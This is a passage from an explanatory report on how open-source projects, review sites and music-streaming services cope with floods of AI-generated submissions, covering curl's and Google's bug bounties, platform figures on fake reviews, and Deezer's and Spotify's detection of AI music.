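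Curl's review bots have a simpler job, because the person who wrote a change can dismiss a bad comment in seconds. Stenberg began trying them in December 2025, and curl now uses GitHub's Copilot and a tool from Augment Code alongside human reviewers. He finds that the bots often point out another problem or two on complicated changes after people have run out of objections. He doesn't think they are good enough to replace human reviewers.

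### Google closes part of its bounty

Google's experience in 2026 looks like the opposite of curl's. In August 2022, it began paying outsiders to report flaws in its open-source software, including the Go programming language and Angular, a toolkit for web applications. Rewards ranged from $100 to $31,337, according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*.

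In March 2026 Google described a "massive surge in AI-generated reports", as Keverenge (2026) recounts in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Some reports contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others described real mistakes that hardly mattered or were in code no attacker could reach. Google stopped paying for certain flaws in its less important projects and demanded stronger evidence for others, such as a fix that the project had already merged or a crash reproduced in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source programs with unusual input. CSO Online (2026) reported this as a ban on AI-generated submissions, but the statement it quoted required proof and didn't forbid any tool.

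The stricter rules were not enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the software itself, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The programme still accepts reports of weaknesses in how Google's projects build and distribute their software. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, adds that Google directed researchers to its other bounties and to a programme that pays for security improvements, and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

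Google paid a record $17.1 million in bug bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). In the spring it raised its top rewards for Android and lowered those for the Chrome browser. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* describes the aim as attracting reports with concrete proof and, ideally, a suggested fix. Google is therefore paying more for the work that AI has done least to make easier, and for some work that its own staff would otherwise have to do.

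### Why the two cases differ

The most obvious difference is that curl had stopped paying for reports and Google hadn't. This could matter because rewards make it worthwhile to send many unchecked reports, and because people who wanted rewards had reason to leave curl for programmes that still paid. The Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for flaws in widely used open-source software, also suspended submissions in 2026.

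But money can't be the whole explanation. One man in Stenberg's audience in February said his project had never offered a bounty and had still seen a 600% increase in such reports. Many of curl's worst reporters seemed to believe they were helping. Some also want credit for a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, which can help them find work in security. Ending the payments didn't reduce the number of reports for long, either. By late May curl was receiving twice as many as in 2025.

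Stenberg credits better AI for the improvement. When someone online asked why the quality had risen so suddenly in March, he replied under his user name, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". This isn't quite right, because curl had stopped paying for reports a month earlier. But the timing of the improvement fits his explanation, and so does its spread. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same flood of good reports, and most of those projects can't have ended a bounty that winter.

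Yet in March, when curl's reports improved, Google complained about a surge of poor ones. Most of the automated submissions Google received in October were still invalid, although senders had access to models at least as good as those available in March. Capable tools also existed before curl's reports improved. In mid-December 2025, all three of curl's confirmed, unpublished vulnerabilities had come from AI-powered tools, while two of that week's six reports were obvious slop. Better AI seems to have made it much easier to submit a valid report, but people can still send unchecked output. Google's phrase "automated submissions" suggests that many of its senders did.

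The contrast between Google's programme and curl may have more to do with who sends the reports than with the kind of software. Google's programme covers many projects of varying importance, and whether a mistake in a shared component matters often depends on the programs that use it, so it is easy to report flaws that nobody can exploit. But other programs build on curl too, and Stenberg complains that AI models find "crazy sequences" of its options that no real user would ever combine. As for the senders, AISLE (2026) says that Stenberg's post about Mythos set off a wave of research on curl. AISLE sells such research and so has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible because any security company would gain publicity by finding what Mythos had missed in a famous program. AISLE's staff have found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities and contributed dozens of code changes.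 Few people who report to a bounty programme have that kind of relationship with the people reading their reports.

The definition of "valid" may explain more than any of these. Google's rules cover flaws that substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of users' data. If Google counts only such flaws as valid, a report of a real but harmless bug is invalid. By that standard, most of curl's reports in its good period were invalid, because only 15–16% described a vulnerability. Of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner, a maintainer who wants to fix every bug would call 91% valid, while a bounty manager would call only 11% valid.

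Google's inbox probably did contain more slop than curl's, because differing definitions of slop can't account for the invented explanations that Google described in March. It is impossible to tell how much more, because Google hasn't published how many reports described a real mistake and how many described nothing at all. The pause proves only that sorting the reports had become more trouble than the good ones were worth.

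Deciding whether a bug counts as a vulnerability can be slow even when everyone agrees on the facts. In late 2025 a researcher reported that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address that began with a dot. Such addresses don't exist on the public internet, and an attacker would generally need access to the victim's own machine. Curl fixed the mistake on 8 December but refused to issue a CVE. The researcher appealed to MITRE, which oversees the CVE catalogue, and the dispute reached curl on 10 February. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and received much the same answer each time. It agreed with curl on 24 June, more than four months after the dispute reached curl.

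### Duplicates and automated triage

AI has made duplicate reports, once rare, common. People who run similar tools on the same code find the same flaws, and curl now receives duplicates that match in more detail than independent human reports would. A duplicate can be accurate and well written and include a working demonstration, so neither a detector for AI-generated text nor a test of whether the program crashes will catch it. A person or a tool has to compare it with earlier reports.

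Private reporting makes this worse, because a second researcher can't see that the first has already reported the bug. The Linux kernel, one of the projects that confirmed the flood of reports to Stenberg, also takes sensitive reports on a private list. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports publicly on GitHub, where anyone can search existing reports before sending another.

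In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that HackerOne should offer projects more tools against slop. His list of requirements in early 2026 included limits on how often a person may report, a minimum account age and a reputation system. He didn't ask for an AI to judge the reports, but others are funding such tools. daily.dev's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* describes $12.5 million from Google, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and OpenAI to give open-source maintainers AI tools for triage. Most of these companies also sell the models that people use to find the flaws and write the reports.

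The scans of curl suggest how such a tool might perform. Running the supplied demonstration would have exposed the fake report of May 2025, but AI-assisted reports now often include demonstrations that work. Since 41 of the 45 claims in November described real problems, the same check would probably have let most of them through. Judging whether a problem threatens anyone takes more time, and both Mythos and the OSS Scanner were weakest at it. A triage tool with the same weakness would move ordinary bugs to the front of the queue for urgent reports.

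The opposite error, in which an AI rejects a genuine vulnerability, is much harder to observe. Stenberg's February slides list "AI security analyzers dismissing valid reports" but give no example, and no documented case appears to be public. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because a project would normally discover such a mistake only if the reporter protested or somebody found the flaw again. Curl publishes rejected reports, which gives outsiders a chance to notice such mistakes. Stenberg also warns in the slides that overloaded people may reject real reports, so the fair comparison is between an AI triage tool and an overloaded maintainer.

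### More correct reports than people can handle

By late May 2026 curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. In *The pressure*, Stenberg says he spends almost all his time on them. For each one he has to verify the claim and judge its severity. If it is real, he writes a fix, finds which version introduced the flaw, and writes a public explanation, while discussing all of this with the reporter and the rest of the team. By October he was saying that a report takes between hours and days. If reports arrived every 20 hours and took an average of one eight-hour day each, they would require about 67 hours of work a week. Stenberg usually works about 50 hours a week on curl, and most of the security team's other members have far less time to give.

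Stenberg's forecasts were also too low. In April he thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and in May he expected at least 60. By 17 November, he said, the team had confirmed 81, as many as the bounty had brought in between 2019 and July 2025.

Curl had the most drastic response, accepting no vulnerability reports during July 2026 except from customers with paid support contracts. The maintainers went back to reviewing other people's changes, took holidays and felt better within days. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He had feared that a month's worth of reports would arrive at once when the form reopened on 3 August, but according to *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, only seven arrived in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. That was about the normal weekly rate in April, even though more than 30 reports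 would have arrived in a normal July. Perhaps many senders had lost interest or never saved what they found. Some may have reported later. The effect on curl's users is unknown, since an attacker who found a flaw in July would have had no reason to tell anyone.

On 15 September, six weeks after the reopening, a researcher at Anthropic using the OSS Scanner reported a flaw that could in rare circumstances let a malicious server run its own code on a machine uploading a file to it. Curl rated the flaw high in severity, a rating it had last given in 2023. The team confirmed the report within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the researcher had found the flaw in July, during the pause, the report might have waited until August. The report was also one of hundreds, nearly all about minor problems, so a project that discarded reports more freely to save time would have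 to be careful not to discard one like it.

Since October, curl has instead tried to increase its review capacity by handling minor reports in public. More than 90% of submissions in recent years could quickly be recognised as below high severity, and anyone can now help assess and fix those. Stenberg admits that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers have more time to study unfixed flaws. The project can't simply ignore the least serious reports, because a researcher it turns away can ask MITRE for a CVE. It has raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, which reduces the number of public warnings, but the bugs still need fixing.

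There is some sign that researchers are running out of flaws to find in curl. Stenberg reported in his October slides that new findings tend to be less serious, though the September flaw is an exception. But the project keeps introducing flaws as it fixes bugs and builds new features. Each time it announces fixes, people also run AI models on them to look for similar mistakes or omissions. In October, Stenberg expected no decline for at least several months.

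Curl had asked Anthropic to scan its code, and the 45 findings in November were mostly correct. The maintainers still needed days of hard work to reach a first verdict on all of them. By 18 November, 11 of the bugs were unfixed, and the maintainers hadn't started on 23 others that Anthropic had sent as ordinary bugs. Users had probably never run into most of the problems, and Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

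## Fake product and business reviews

A software maintainer can test a vulnerability report by running the attack, but Trustpilot, a site where anyone can rate a business, has no comparable way to find out whether a plumber turned up three hours late. Review sites therefore depend heavily on what they know about the account that posted a review.

In 2023 the UK's business department estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake, according to *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The department defined a fake review as one that doesn't reflect a genuine experience and aims to mislead shoppers. Both people and AI write fake reviews, so the estimate doesn't measure AI slop alone. Meng and colleagues consider the true scale of review fraud unknown.

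### How much the text gives away

A filter can look for copied sentences, exaggerated praise or a lack of detail about the purchase. These checks worked better when people sold fakes in bulk and reused the wording. A language model can word every review differently and add convincing details, such as a lid that cracked in the second week.

Reviews give tools that detect AI-written text little to work with. In a sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, Meng and colleagues found that the average length was 30 words and that a tenth of the reviews had fewer than four words. Some commercial detectors do badly on passages of under 50 words.

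The researchers took 25 of those reviews and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more from product descriptions. Their prompt asked for slang, uneven lengths and about five mistakes in every ten reviews. Then 300 British adults, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, tried to tell the two kinds apart. They were right 50.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Language models did no better, and some did worse.

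People distrusted enthusiastic reviews but often believed invented complaints, which rivals could use to hurt a business. The models tended to accept reviews as real. A site that screened its reviews only by asking a chatbot would block few genuine ones but let most of the fakes through.

The test covered only 50 reviews from one product category, and o1 dates from 2024. The "real" reviews were also a random sample from Amazon, so a few of them may have been paid reviews.

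Classifiers trained to detect AI-written reviews can do far better on text like their training data. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, trained one on AI-written reviews of businesses on Google. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of AI texts caught, was 99.98% on similar reviews but lower on an outside benchmark of Reddit posts, news and film reviews. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would miss fake reviews written by people.

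### What the account gives away

Suppose a restaurant owner asks a chatbot for 50 five-star reviews. The texts may have nothing in common, but the owner still needs 50 accounts to post them from, and a site can look for several kinds of evidence:

- Accounts that the owner created on one phone share a device and an internet address. Amazon checks accounts' links to one another, their sign-in activity and their review history. Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, put public alerts on 363 business pages in 2025 after detecting many suspicious positive reviews from a single internet address, or reviewers who seemed to belong to a group trading in reviews.
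- Fifty reviews in a week stand out at a restaurant that normally gets two.
- An online shop can check whether the reviewer bought the product. Trustpilot doesn't sell the products and services that people review there, so it has no sales records of its own to consult.
- If the owner hires accounts that also work for other clients, those accounts will have reviewed an odd set of businesses in common.

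A site can find the last pattern with graph analysis, which links each account to the businesses it has reviewed and looks for groups of accounts with unusually many businesses in common. The consumer organisation Which? did this by hand in about 2022, after buying reviews for an invented company called Gold Lion Labs. Walsh reports in *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* that the 19 Facebook profiles that praised the company had also reviewed 168 other businesses in common. One person had rated a mechanic in west London, a wheel repairer in Texas, a bail bondsman in Connecticut and a removal firm in Canada. All 19 profiles had given five stars to the same Mexican restaurant in Oregon. If one account in 10,000 had reviewed that restaurant, the chance that three unrelated accounts all had would be one in a trillion.

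Using a chatbot to write better reviews doesn't remove this evidence. The seller can avoid reusing accounts, but then the business has a suspicious number of first-time reviewers. At one business that Which? examined on Trustpilot, first-time reviewers had left 91% of the five-star ratings.

All these patterns can also be innocent. More than 23 million people posted their first Trustpilot review in 2025, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026), and the site received about 70 million reviews that year. A filter that distrusted all first-time reviewers would flag up to a third of that year's reviews. Sudden bursts of reviews can also have legitimate causes. Trustpilot's "Write A Review Week" in October 2025 raised the number of American reviews that month by 28%.

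The hardest fake reviews to catch come from real customers. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers who use Facebook and other platforms to offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. Someone who accepts has a genuine account, their own phone and possibly a genuine purchase record. Meng and colleagues recommend purchase verification as the defence against machine-written fakes. It would stop a person with only a chatbot, but it does little against customers recruited this way, who can also use AI to write their reviews.

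Yelp looks for offers to trade or pay for reviews. In 2025 it found more than 1,100 groups, posts or people making such offers, 45% more than in 2024. It sent over 1,020 reports to other platforms, which acted on 60% of them.

### What the platforms report

People can read only a fraction of the reviews that platforms receive. In 2023, Google Maps was already receiving more than 20 million reviews, photos and other contributions a day (Wichiencharoen, 2023, *How Google Maps protects against fake content*). The table shows the latest usable annual figures from five companies.

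| Platform and year | Reviews received | Blocked or removed | Suspected AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, 2025 | 70 million | 7.8 million fakes (11%) | – |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 31.1 million | 2.7 million frauds (8.7%) | 214,000 (0.7%) |
| Google Maps, 2025 | About 1.3 billion | 292 million that broke any rule (23%) | – |
| Amazon, 2024 | – | 275 million suspected fakes | – |
| Yelp, 2025 | 22 million | 11% removed, 17% not recommended | Nearly 500,000 (2.3%) |

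Each company counts something different, so the percentages don't show which site has the most fakes. Google's total covers every breach of its review policies. Yelp's 11% includes all the reviews it removes when it closes an account. That share was 3% in 2024, when Yelp received about 21 million reviews. Fake reviews may explain little of the jump, because in 2025 Yelp also removed more than 889,800 accounts that scammers had set up to pose as airline phone support. Yelp hasn't said how many reviews it removed with them.

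Software does most of the review screening at Trustpilot and Tripadvisor. According to Trustpilot's *Results for the year ended 31 December 2025* (2026), software identified and removed 91% of the 7.8 million fake reviews, using patterns in "hundreds of metadata points" about each review. The share was about 70% in 2020, based on figures from DIGIT. At Tripadvisor in 2024, software passed 87.8% of reviews, rejected 7.3% and sent 4.9%, or about 1.5 million, to human moderators, according to 10 Minutes News for Hoteliers (2025).

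Software removed 91% of the fake reviews that Trustpilot found in 2025, but that share doesn't include fakes that went undetected. It can also rise while people's workload grows. In 2024, software removed 90% of 4.5 million fakes, which left about 450,000 for other methods. In 2025, the remaining 9% came to about 700,000. Trustpilot still cut its moderation costs by changing suppliers and using more AI, and it says that cases now take less time to resolve.

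Amazon counts only the reviews it blocked before they appeared. That number rose from more than 250 million in 2023 (Amazon, 2024) to more than 275 million in 2024. For 2025, Amazon gives only "hundreds of millions", which is too vague to compare. In *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy*, Google says it caught the "vast majority" of the 240 million reviews it removed in 2024 before anyone saw them, but gives no percentage.

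### What a rising count can mean

The number of reviews Trustpilot removed rose 73% in a year, from 4.5 million to 7.8 million. A site's removals equal the number of fakes it receives multiplied by the share it catches, plus any genuine reviews it removes by mistake. The table shows two hypothetical explanations for Trustpilot's actual totals, ignoring mistaken removals.

| | Fakes received | Share caught | Removed | Left on the site |
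|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better filter, 2024 | 10 million | 45% | 4.5 million | 5.5 million |
| Better filter, 2025 | 10 million | 78% | 7.8 million | 2.2 million |
| More fakes, 2024 | 6 million | 75% | 4.5 million | 1.5 million |
| More fakes, 2025 | 10.4 million | 75% | 7.8 million | 2.6 million |

Trustpilot could publish the same removal figures whether readers see less than half as many fakes as before or 73% more.

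Trustpilot has attributed the rise in removals to both better detection and more fake reviews. When it announced the 2024 figures, it credited better technology, and TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI* reports a 53% rise in automatic removals over 2023. In March 2026 Trustpilot said its detection was increasingly effective but that it was also seeing "increased fake review volume". By November it was warning that "bad actors" were using AI to scale up, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026).

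The volume of fake reviews has plausibly grown, since AI has made them cheaper to write. AI may also have made them more valuable, because chatbots now draw on review sites when people ask which business to use. Research commissioned by Trustpilot found that a sample of 804,491 AI answers about 1,926 brands cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site.

The number of reviews Google removes can closely follow the number people write. Google blocked or removed 55 million reviews in 2020, 20 million fewer than in 2019, and *A look at how we tackle fake and fraudulent contributed content* attributes the fall to people going out less and writing fewer reviews. Because removals can change with volume, the 40% rise in 2024 is weak evidence that Google's filters had improved, although Google credited AI models such as Gemini. Search Engine Land's *Google credits Gemini for better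 detection of fake business reviews* repeats Google's explanation but doesn't estimate how many fakes remained.

### Audits from outside

Counting the fake reviews that a site's filter misses requires a way to identify them without relying on that filter. Which? did this by buying fake reviews. Brokers were selling them for as little as £4 each, and the broker that Which? used placed 19 on Google within a week. On Trustpilot, after three weeks, Gold Lion Labs had 19 five-star reviews and a score of 4.6, against an average of 3.6 for its type of business. Two of those reviewers had posted the same French text saying that the company and its reviews were fake, which would have been easy to catch.

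Which? reported 29 fake profiles to Facebook, which at first removed 18. Facebook removed the rest more than a month later, after further pressure.

An earlier investigation looked instead for suspicious patterns in existing reviews. After Which? contacted Tripadvisor about the site's top-rated hotel in Jordan, Tripadvisor removed 730 of the hotel's five-star reviews, according to *Fake TripAdvisor reviews push world's best hotels up the rankings* (2019). Tripadvisor nevertheless called the investigation's method flawed and said it relied on too many assumptions.

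Both investigations found serious misses, but neither gives a miss rate. Which? chose hotels that looked suspicious, and the broker may have submitted many more than 19 reviews to each site before enough of them stayed up. Both investigations also predate ChatGPT, so they show that human brokers could already get fakes past the filters, but not how the same sites handle AI-written fakes now.

In a more recent study, Reviewflowz, which sells tools for managing reviews, and its partner Cartelis tracked nearly five million Google reviews in the United States and Europe for two weeks in August 2026 (Sterling, 2026, *Review Removals, SMB Misalignment, AEO a Mistake?, Local Product Inventory, ChatGPT Search*). Within seven days, 1.95% of new reviews had disappeared (Rijo, 2026, *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days*).

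This allows a rough check on Google's claim that it stops the "vast majority" of bad reviews early. Google's *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* reports more than a billion reviews published in 2025. If about 2% of new reviews vanished that year too, that would be some 20 million, or 7% of the 292 million that Google blocked or removed. The other 93% would have been blocked before publication or removed after the first week. The estimate is consistent with Google's claim, but it uses a two-week rate from a different year, and some reviewers delete their own reviews.

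The study also tested the effect of a rule that Google introduced in April about reviews naming members of staff, which businesses often encourage. In their first week, these reviews disappeared at 1.01 times the rate of others, so the rule had almost no visible effect on them in that time. Google may have blocked some before they appeared, but nobody outside the company could count those.

### Honest reviewers

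The table's two counts of AI-written reviews are not counts of fakes. Becky Foley, Tripadvisor's head of trust and safety, told CNBC that most AI-written reviews come from ordinary travellers who want to sound more polished. Tripadvisor removes them anyway because it doesn't want "a sea of sameness". If Foley is right, most of the 214,000 reviews that Tripadvisor removed for being AI-written described real stays. Many of them weren't slop by the definition used here, because a reader could have learned something from them. The rule presumably affects people writing in a second language most.

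Far more fakes came from businesses and their staff. Tripadvisor (2025) found that 54% of the fraud it detected was "boosting", in which a business or people connected with it post favourable reviews. Schemes that rewarded employees for positive reviews accounted for 360,000 of the removed reviews. Some of those people may have used a chatbot, but the company caught them for posting reviews in exchange for rewards.

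Yelp also forbids reviewers to write with outside AI tools, so its 500,000 probably includes honest customers. Yelp doesn't explain its recommendation software's decisions, and employees can't override them for an individual business. The ban on overrides is meant to prevent favouritism, but it also stops staff from restoring a genuine review that the software has misjudged. In 2025 the software didn't recommend 17% of reviews, about 3.7 million, some because they contained too little detail.

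None of the companies' headline figures measures how many genuine reviews the company removed by mistake. If about 62 million of Trustpilot's 2025 reviews were genuine and its filter wrongly removed 1% of them, 620,000 of the 7.8 million reviews it removed as fake, or about 8%, would be genuine. Many of the people who wrote them would never find out, because few people check whether their reviews are still up.

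## Filtering of music, video, social posts and e-mail

A music-streaming service has more options than a review site, which mostly decides whether a review appears. It can leave a suspicious song online but stop recommending it and stop paying the uploader, which removes most of the reason for uploading it. Deezer, a French service, has published the idea behind its AI-music detector and regularly releases figures on what the detector finds.

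### Traces in the audio

Many music generators first compute a compact version of a song, then expand it into a full recording with an operation called deconvolution. To turn 6,000 numbers a second into 48,000, for example, a deconvolution step puts seven zeros after each original number and smooths the result with a short filter. Inserting the zeros repeats the sound's frequency pattern at higher frequencies. Because music has most of its energy at the lowest frequencies, each repeat adds a small spike, here at 6,000, 12,000, 18,000 and 24,000 hertz. The filter is too short to remove the spikes, and a generator that stacks several such steps also copies the earlier spikes, producing a dense and distinctive pattern.

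*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by researchers at Deezer, proves that the positions of these spikes depend on the generator's design, not on the songs it learned from. The paper's detector averages a track's frequencies over time, subtracts the smooth part to leave only the narrow spikes, and feeds the result into a simple statistical formula. It was more than 99% accurate in several tests, including some on songs from the commercial generators Suno and Udio. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, says in TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers* that his team tried more complicated methods before finding that it "didn't actually need a big AI".

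Asking Suno for a different style of song doesn't move the spikes in the audio's frequency spectrum, whereas a sender can change the word choices that text detectors rely on by asking for a different style of writing. Each generator design leaves its own pattern of spikes, so Deezer can usually tell which generator made a track. But a generator with a new design may leave a pattern that the detector wasn't trained on.

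Deezer describes the tracks it flags as "fully AI-generated", which is more than its method can show. Moussallam told TechRadar that the tool measures how strong the traces are and can't determine whether a person wrote the lyrics or played some of the parts. Musicians increasingly use AI tools for parts of a song, and his team is trying to examine each part separately.

### How often the detector is wrong

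Deezer says in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 tracks of each kind, that would mean about 180 misses and fewer than nine false positives. Deezer labels whole albums instead of single tracks to reduce errors further.

*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) compared the published method with ten other detectors on human music and songs from ten generators. The method had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on AI and human tracks) of 97.6%, but it did badly on several generators left out of its training data. It also correctly identified 94.4% of 8,672 human recordings uploaded before 2010, which means it wrongly flagged about 490 as AI-generated. At Deezer's claimed false-positive rate, it would have flagged fewer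 than one.

This doesn't refute Deezer's figure, because the company's working tool adds several layers to the published method, as Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues explain in *AI-Music Detection*, the notes that accompany the code. Nobody outside the company can test those layers from the published code, so outsiders have to trust Deezer's claim of 1 in 10,000.

Liu and colleagues also altered AI tracks in ways that are common in music production or that someone might use to evade detection. The table shows the percentage of altered tracks that each of three detectors mistook for human music. ResNet18+Spec is a neural network trained on images of the sound's frequencies, and Ircam Amplify is a commercial product.

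| Alteration | Deezer's published method | ResNet18+Spec | Ircam Amplify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 12.3 | 0.9 | 63.6 |
| AAC compression | 7.7 | 0.1 | 26.2 |
| Volume adjustment | 5.2 | 2.0 | 41.9 |
| Added noise | 19.6 | 5.2 | 46.2 |
| Changed pitch or tempo | 93.6 | 11.3 | 42.1 |
| AI remix of a human recording | 36.8 | 0.0 | 39.6 |

The neural network was right on less than 60% of the recordings from before 2010, so a service that adopted it as tested would flag more than 40% of such music as AI-made. The published Deezer method is easier to fool but much less likely to flag human-made music.

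The method is weak against pitch changes because speeding up a song by 10% moves a spike at 6,000 hertz to 6,600, where the detector doesn't check for it. Free software can do this, and people who post sped-up songs on TikTok do it for fun. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, a paper with two Deezer co-authors, found that the older method caught almost no AI songs after a speed change when trained only on unaltered ones.

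Speeding a song up multiplies every frequency by the same number, which on a logarithmic scale shifts the generator's pattern sideways without changing its shape. The new detector slides a template of the pattern along this scale and takes the best match, which also measures the speed change. After training on altered songs, it had an F1 score of 98.6% on speed-changed tracks from a recent version of Suno, compared with 67.5% for the older method. When the researchers changed the pitch but kept the song's length, its F1 score fell to 27.9%. Its scores still separated AI from human songs well, so a different threshold might recover much of the loss. The detector also has to be trained on examples from each new generator.

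### Uploads, listening and fraud

The AI-generated share of new music on Deezer has grown about fivefold since the company began counting. The table combines Deezer's announcements with reports by TechRadar, The Next Web (*Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI*, 2026) and the law firm Venable (2026).

| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | – | About 10% |
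| April 2025 | – | 18% |
| End of 2025 | – | Just over 30% |
| April 2026 | Nearly 75,000 | About 44% |
| June 2026 | About 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |

The share is presumably a little under half on an ordinary day. The daily number also seems to have stopped growing over the summer of 2026, though three months is too short to call it a plateau.

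Deezer's totals for AI tracks don't quite match its daily figures. The company counted more than 13.4 million in 2025, and *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) gives a total of more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. That leaves roughly 28 million for the first eight months of 2026, or about 117,000 a day, but Deezer was receiving at most about 90,000 a day. The likeliest explanation is that Deezer also rescanned older music with an improved detector, in which case its earlier detector had missed some AI tracks.

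AI tracks get only 1% to 3% of all streams on Deezer, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Streaming services generally pay musicians from a shared pool according to their number of plays, so a person who sets bots to play their own uploads takes money from other musicians. Venable describes a musician in North Carolina who pleaded guilty in 2026 to collecting more than $8 million this way, with hundreds of thousands of AI songs that bots had streamed billions of times. Using many songs can help hide the fraud, because a million plays of one unknown song would stand out, whereas ten plays each of 100,000 songs might not.

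If AI tracks get 2% of streams on Deezer and 85% of those streams are fake, the fake ones make up 1.7% of all streams, or about a fifth of the fraud on the service. If AI tracks got 3% of streams, they would account for about a third of the fraud. Most streaming fraud on Deezer therefore uses music that the company counts as human-made. AI has made the fraud easier, but a service would still have to look for bots if it banned every AI song.

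Deezer doesn't pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent, whoever made the song. This reduces V in the sender's rule, p × V > c, to zero for anyone whose bots Deezer catches, even if the uploader has changed a song's speed to hide its origin. Deezer also automatically keeps detected AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. In July 2026 it announced that it would delete AI tracks that had been used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months. The six-month rule is easy to apply because nobody has to judge the songs.

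Deezer attributes the low share of listening to its ban on recommending AI tracks. This is plausible but hard to check, because most new songs by unknown uploaders would get few plays anyway and Deezer has no comparable group of AI tracks that it continued to recommend. The 1–3% share also depends on how many AI songs the detector catches, because Deezer would count plays of undetected ones as plays of human music.

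### Other services' listeners

People who switch to Deezer can bring their playlists, so the company can run its detector on what listeners collected elsewhere. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026 had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. But 74% of the streaming users surveyed thought they had none.

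The 57% is sensitive to small errors, because a person needs only one flagged track to count. Suppose a new member brings 1,000 human-made songs. At Deezer's claimed false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector would have a 10% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. At a rate of 1 in 1,200, the chance would be 57%, and the whole finding could consist of errors. Labelling whole albums makes scattered mistakes less likely, and most of the 57% would stand at Deezer's claimed rate, but that rate has to be nearly right. Deezer also has an interest in a high figure, because it sells the detector to other companies and gains customers if rival services look contaminated. People who leave another service may include many who were annoyed by its AI music. One AI song in a playlist also doesn't show that a service's filter failed, since the listener may like it.

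People are less hostile to AI music than the demand for labels suggests. In the 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80% wanted labels on AI music, but only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter it out, down from 45% a year earlier. Deezer plans to add a setting by the end of 2026 that removes AI music from a user's search results. A streaming service can let each listener choose, whereas a software project has to make one decision for everyone about whether to accept a change.

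### Spotify's rules

Spotify, a much larger service, allows AI music and focuses on how people upload it. Its spam filter, announced in September 2025, looks for mass uploads, duplicates with altered details, titles written to exploit search, and tracks just over 30 seconds long, the length at which a play starts to earn money. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*, the filter flags both the tracks and the uploaders and stops recommending them. None of these signs depends on whether AI made the music. Spotify's *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception* attributes the spam to the company's growing payments to the music industry, which rose from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024.

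In October 2026 Spotify reported that it had kept more than 50 million spam and slop tracks out of recommendations that year and had removed more than 75 million tracks altogether. Spotify had already announced the 75 million figure in September 2025, and EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) points out that this time the company didn't say which period it covered. Adding the two figures may therefore combine different years, and the tracks that Spotify stopped recommending can still be on the service. As with Trustpilot's removals, neither number measures how well the filter works.

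Houghton (2026) writes in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* that Spotify also uses listeners' behaviour, such as how often they skip a song. This is a way to judge quality without a reviewer or an AI judge, but somebody has to hear the song first, and it can't find slop that people are content to leave playing in the background.

Since September 2026 Spotify has put an "AI Persona" badge on artists whose public identity appears to be a realistic AI invention. The badge depends on the artist's claimed identity rather than how they made the music, so a real singer who uses AI on every song can avoid it. Artists can declare a persona themselves, and Spotify's reviewers check profiles that have reached a certain audience. This limit saves a lot of work because most uploads never find an audience. By default Spotify doesn't recommend music by AI personas, although people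 who follow one may still see it.

Spotify notifies artists when its reviewers give them the badge, and they can appeal. Its announcement came out before the badges appeared, so it doesn't include a count of mistakes. It is harder for musicians to dispute a decision when their song is dropped from recommendations without notice, because they see only that fewer people are listening, which could have many other causes.

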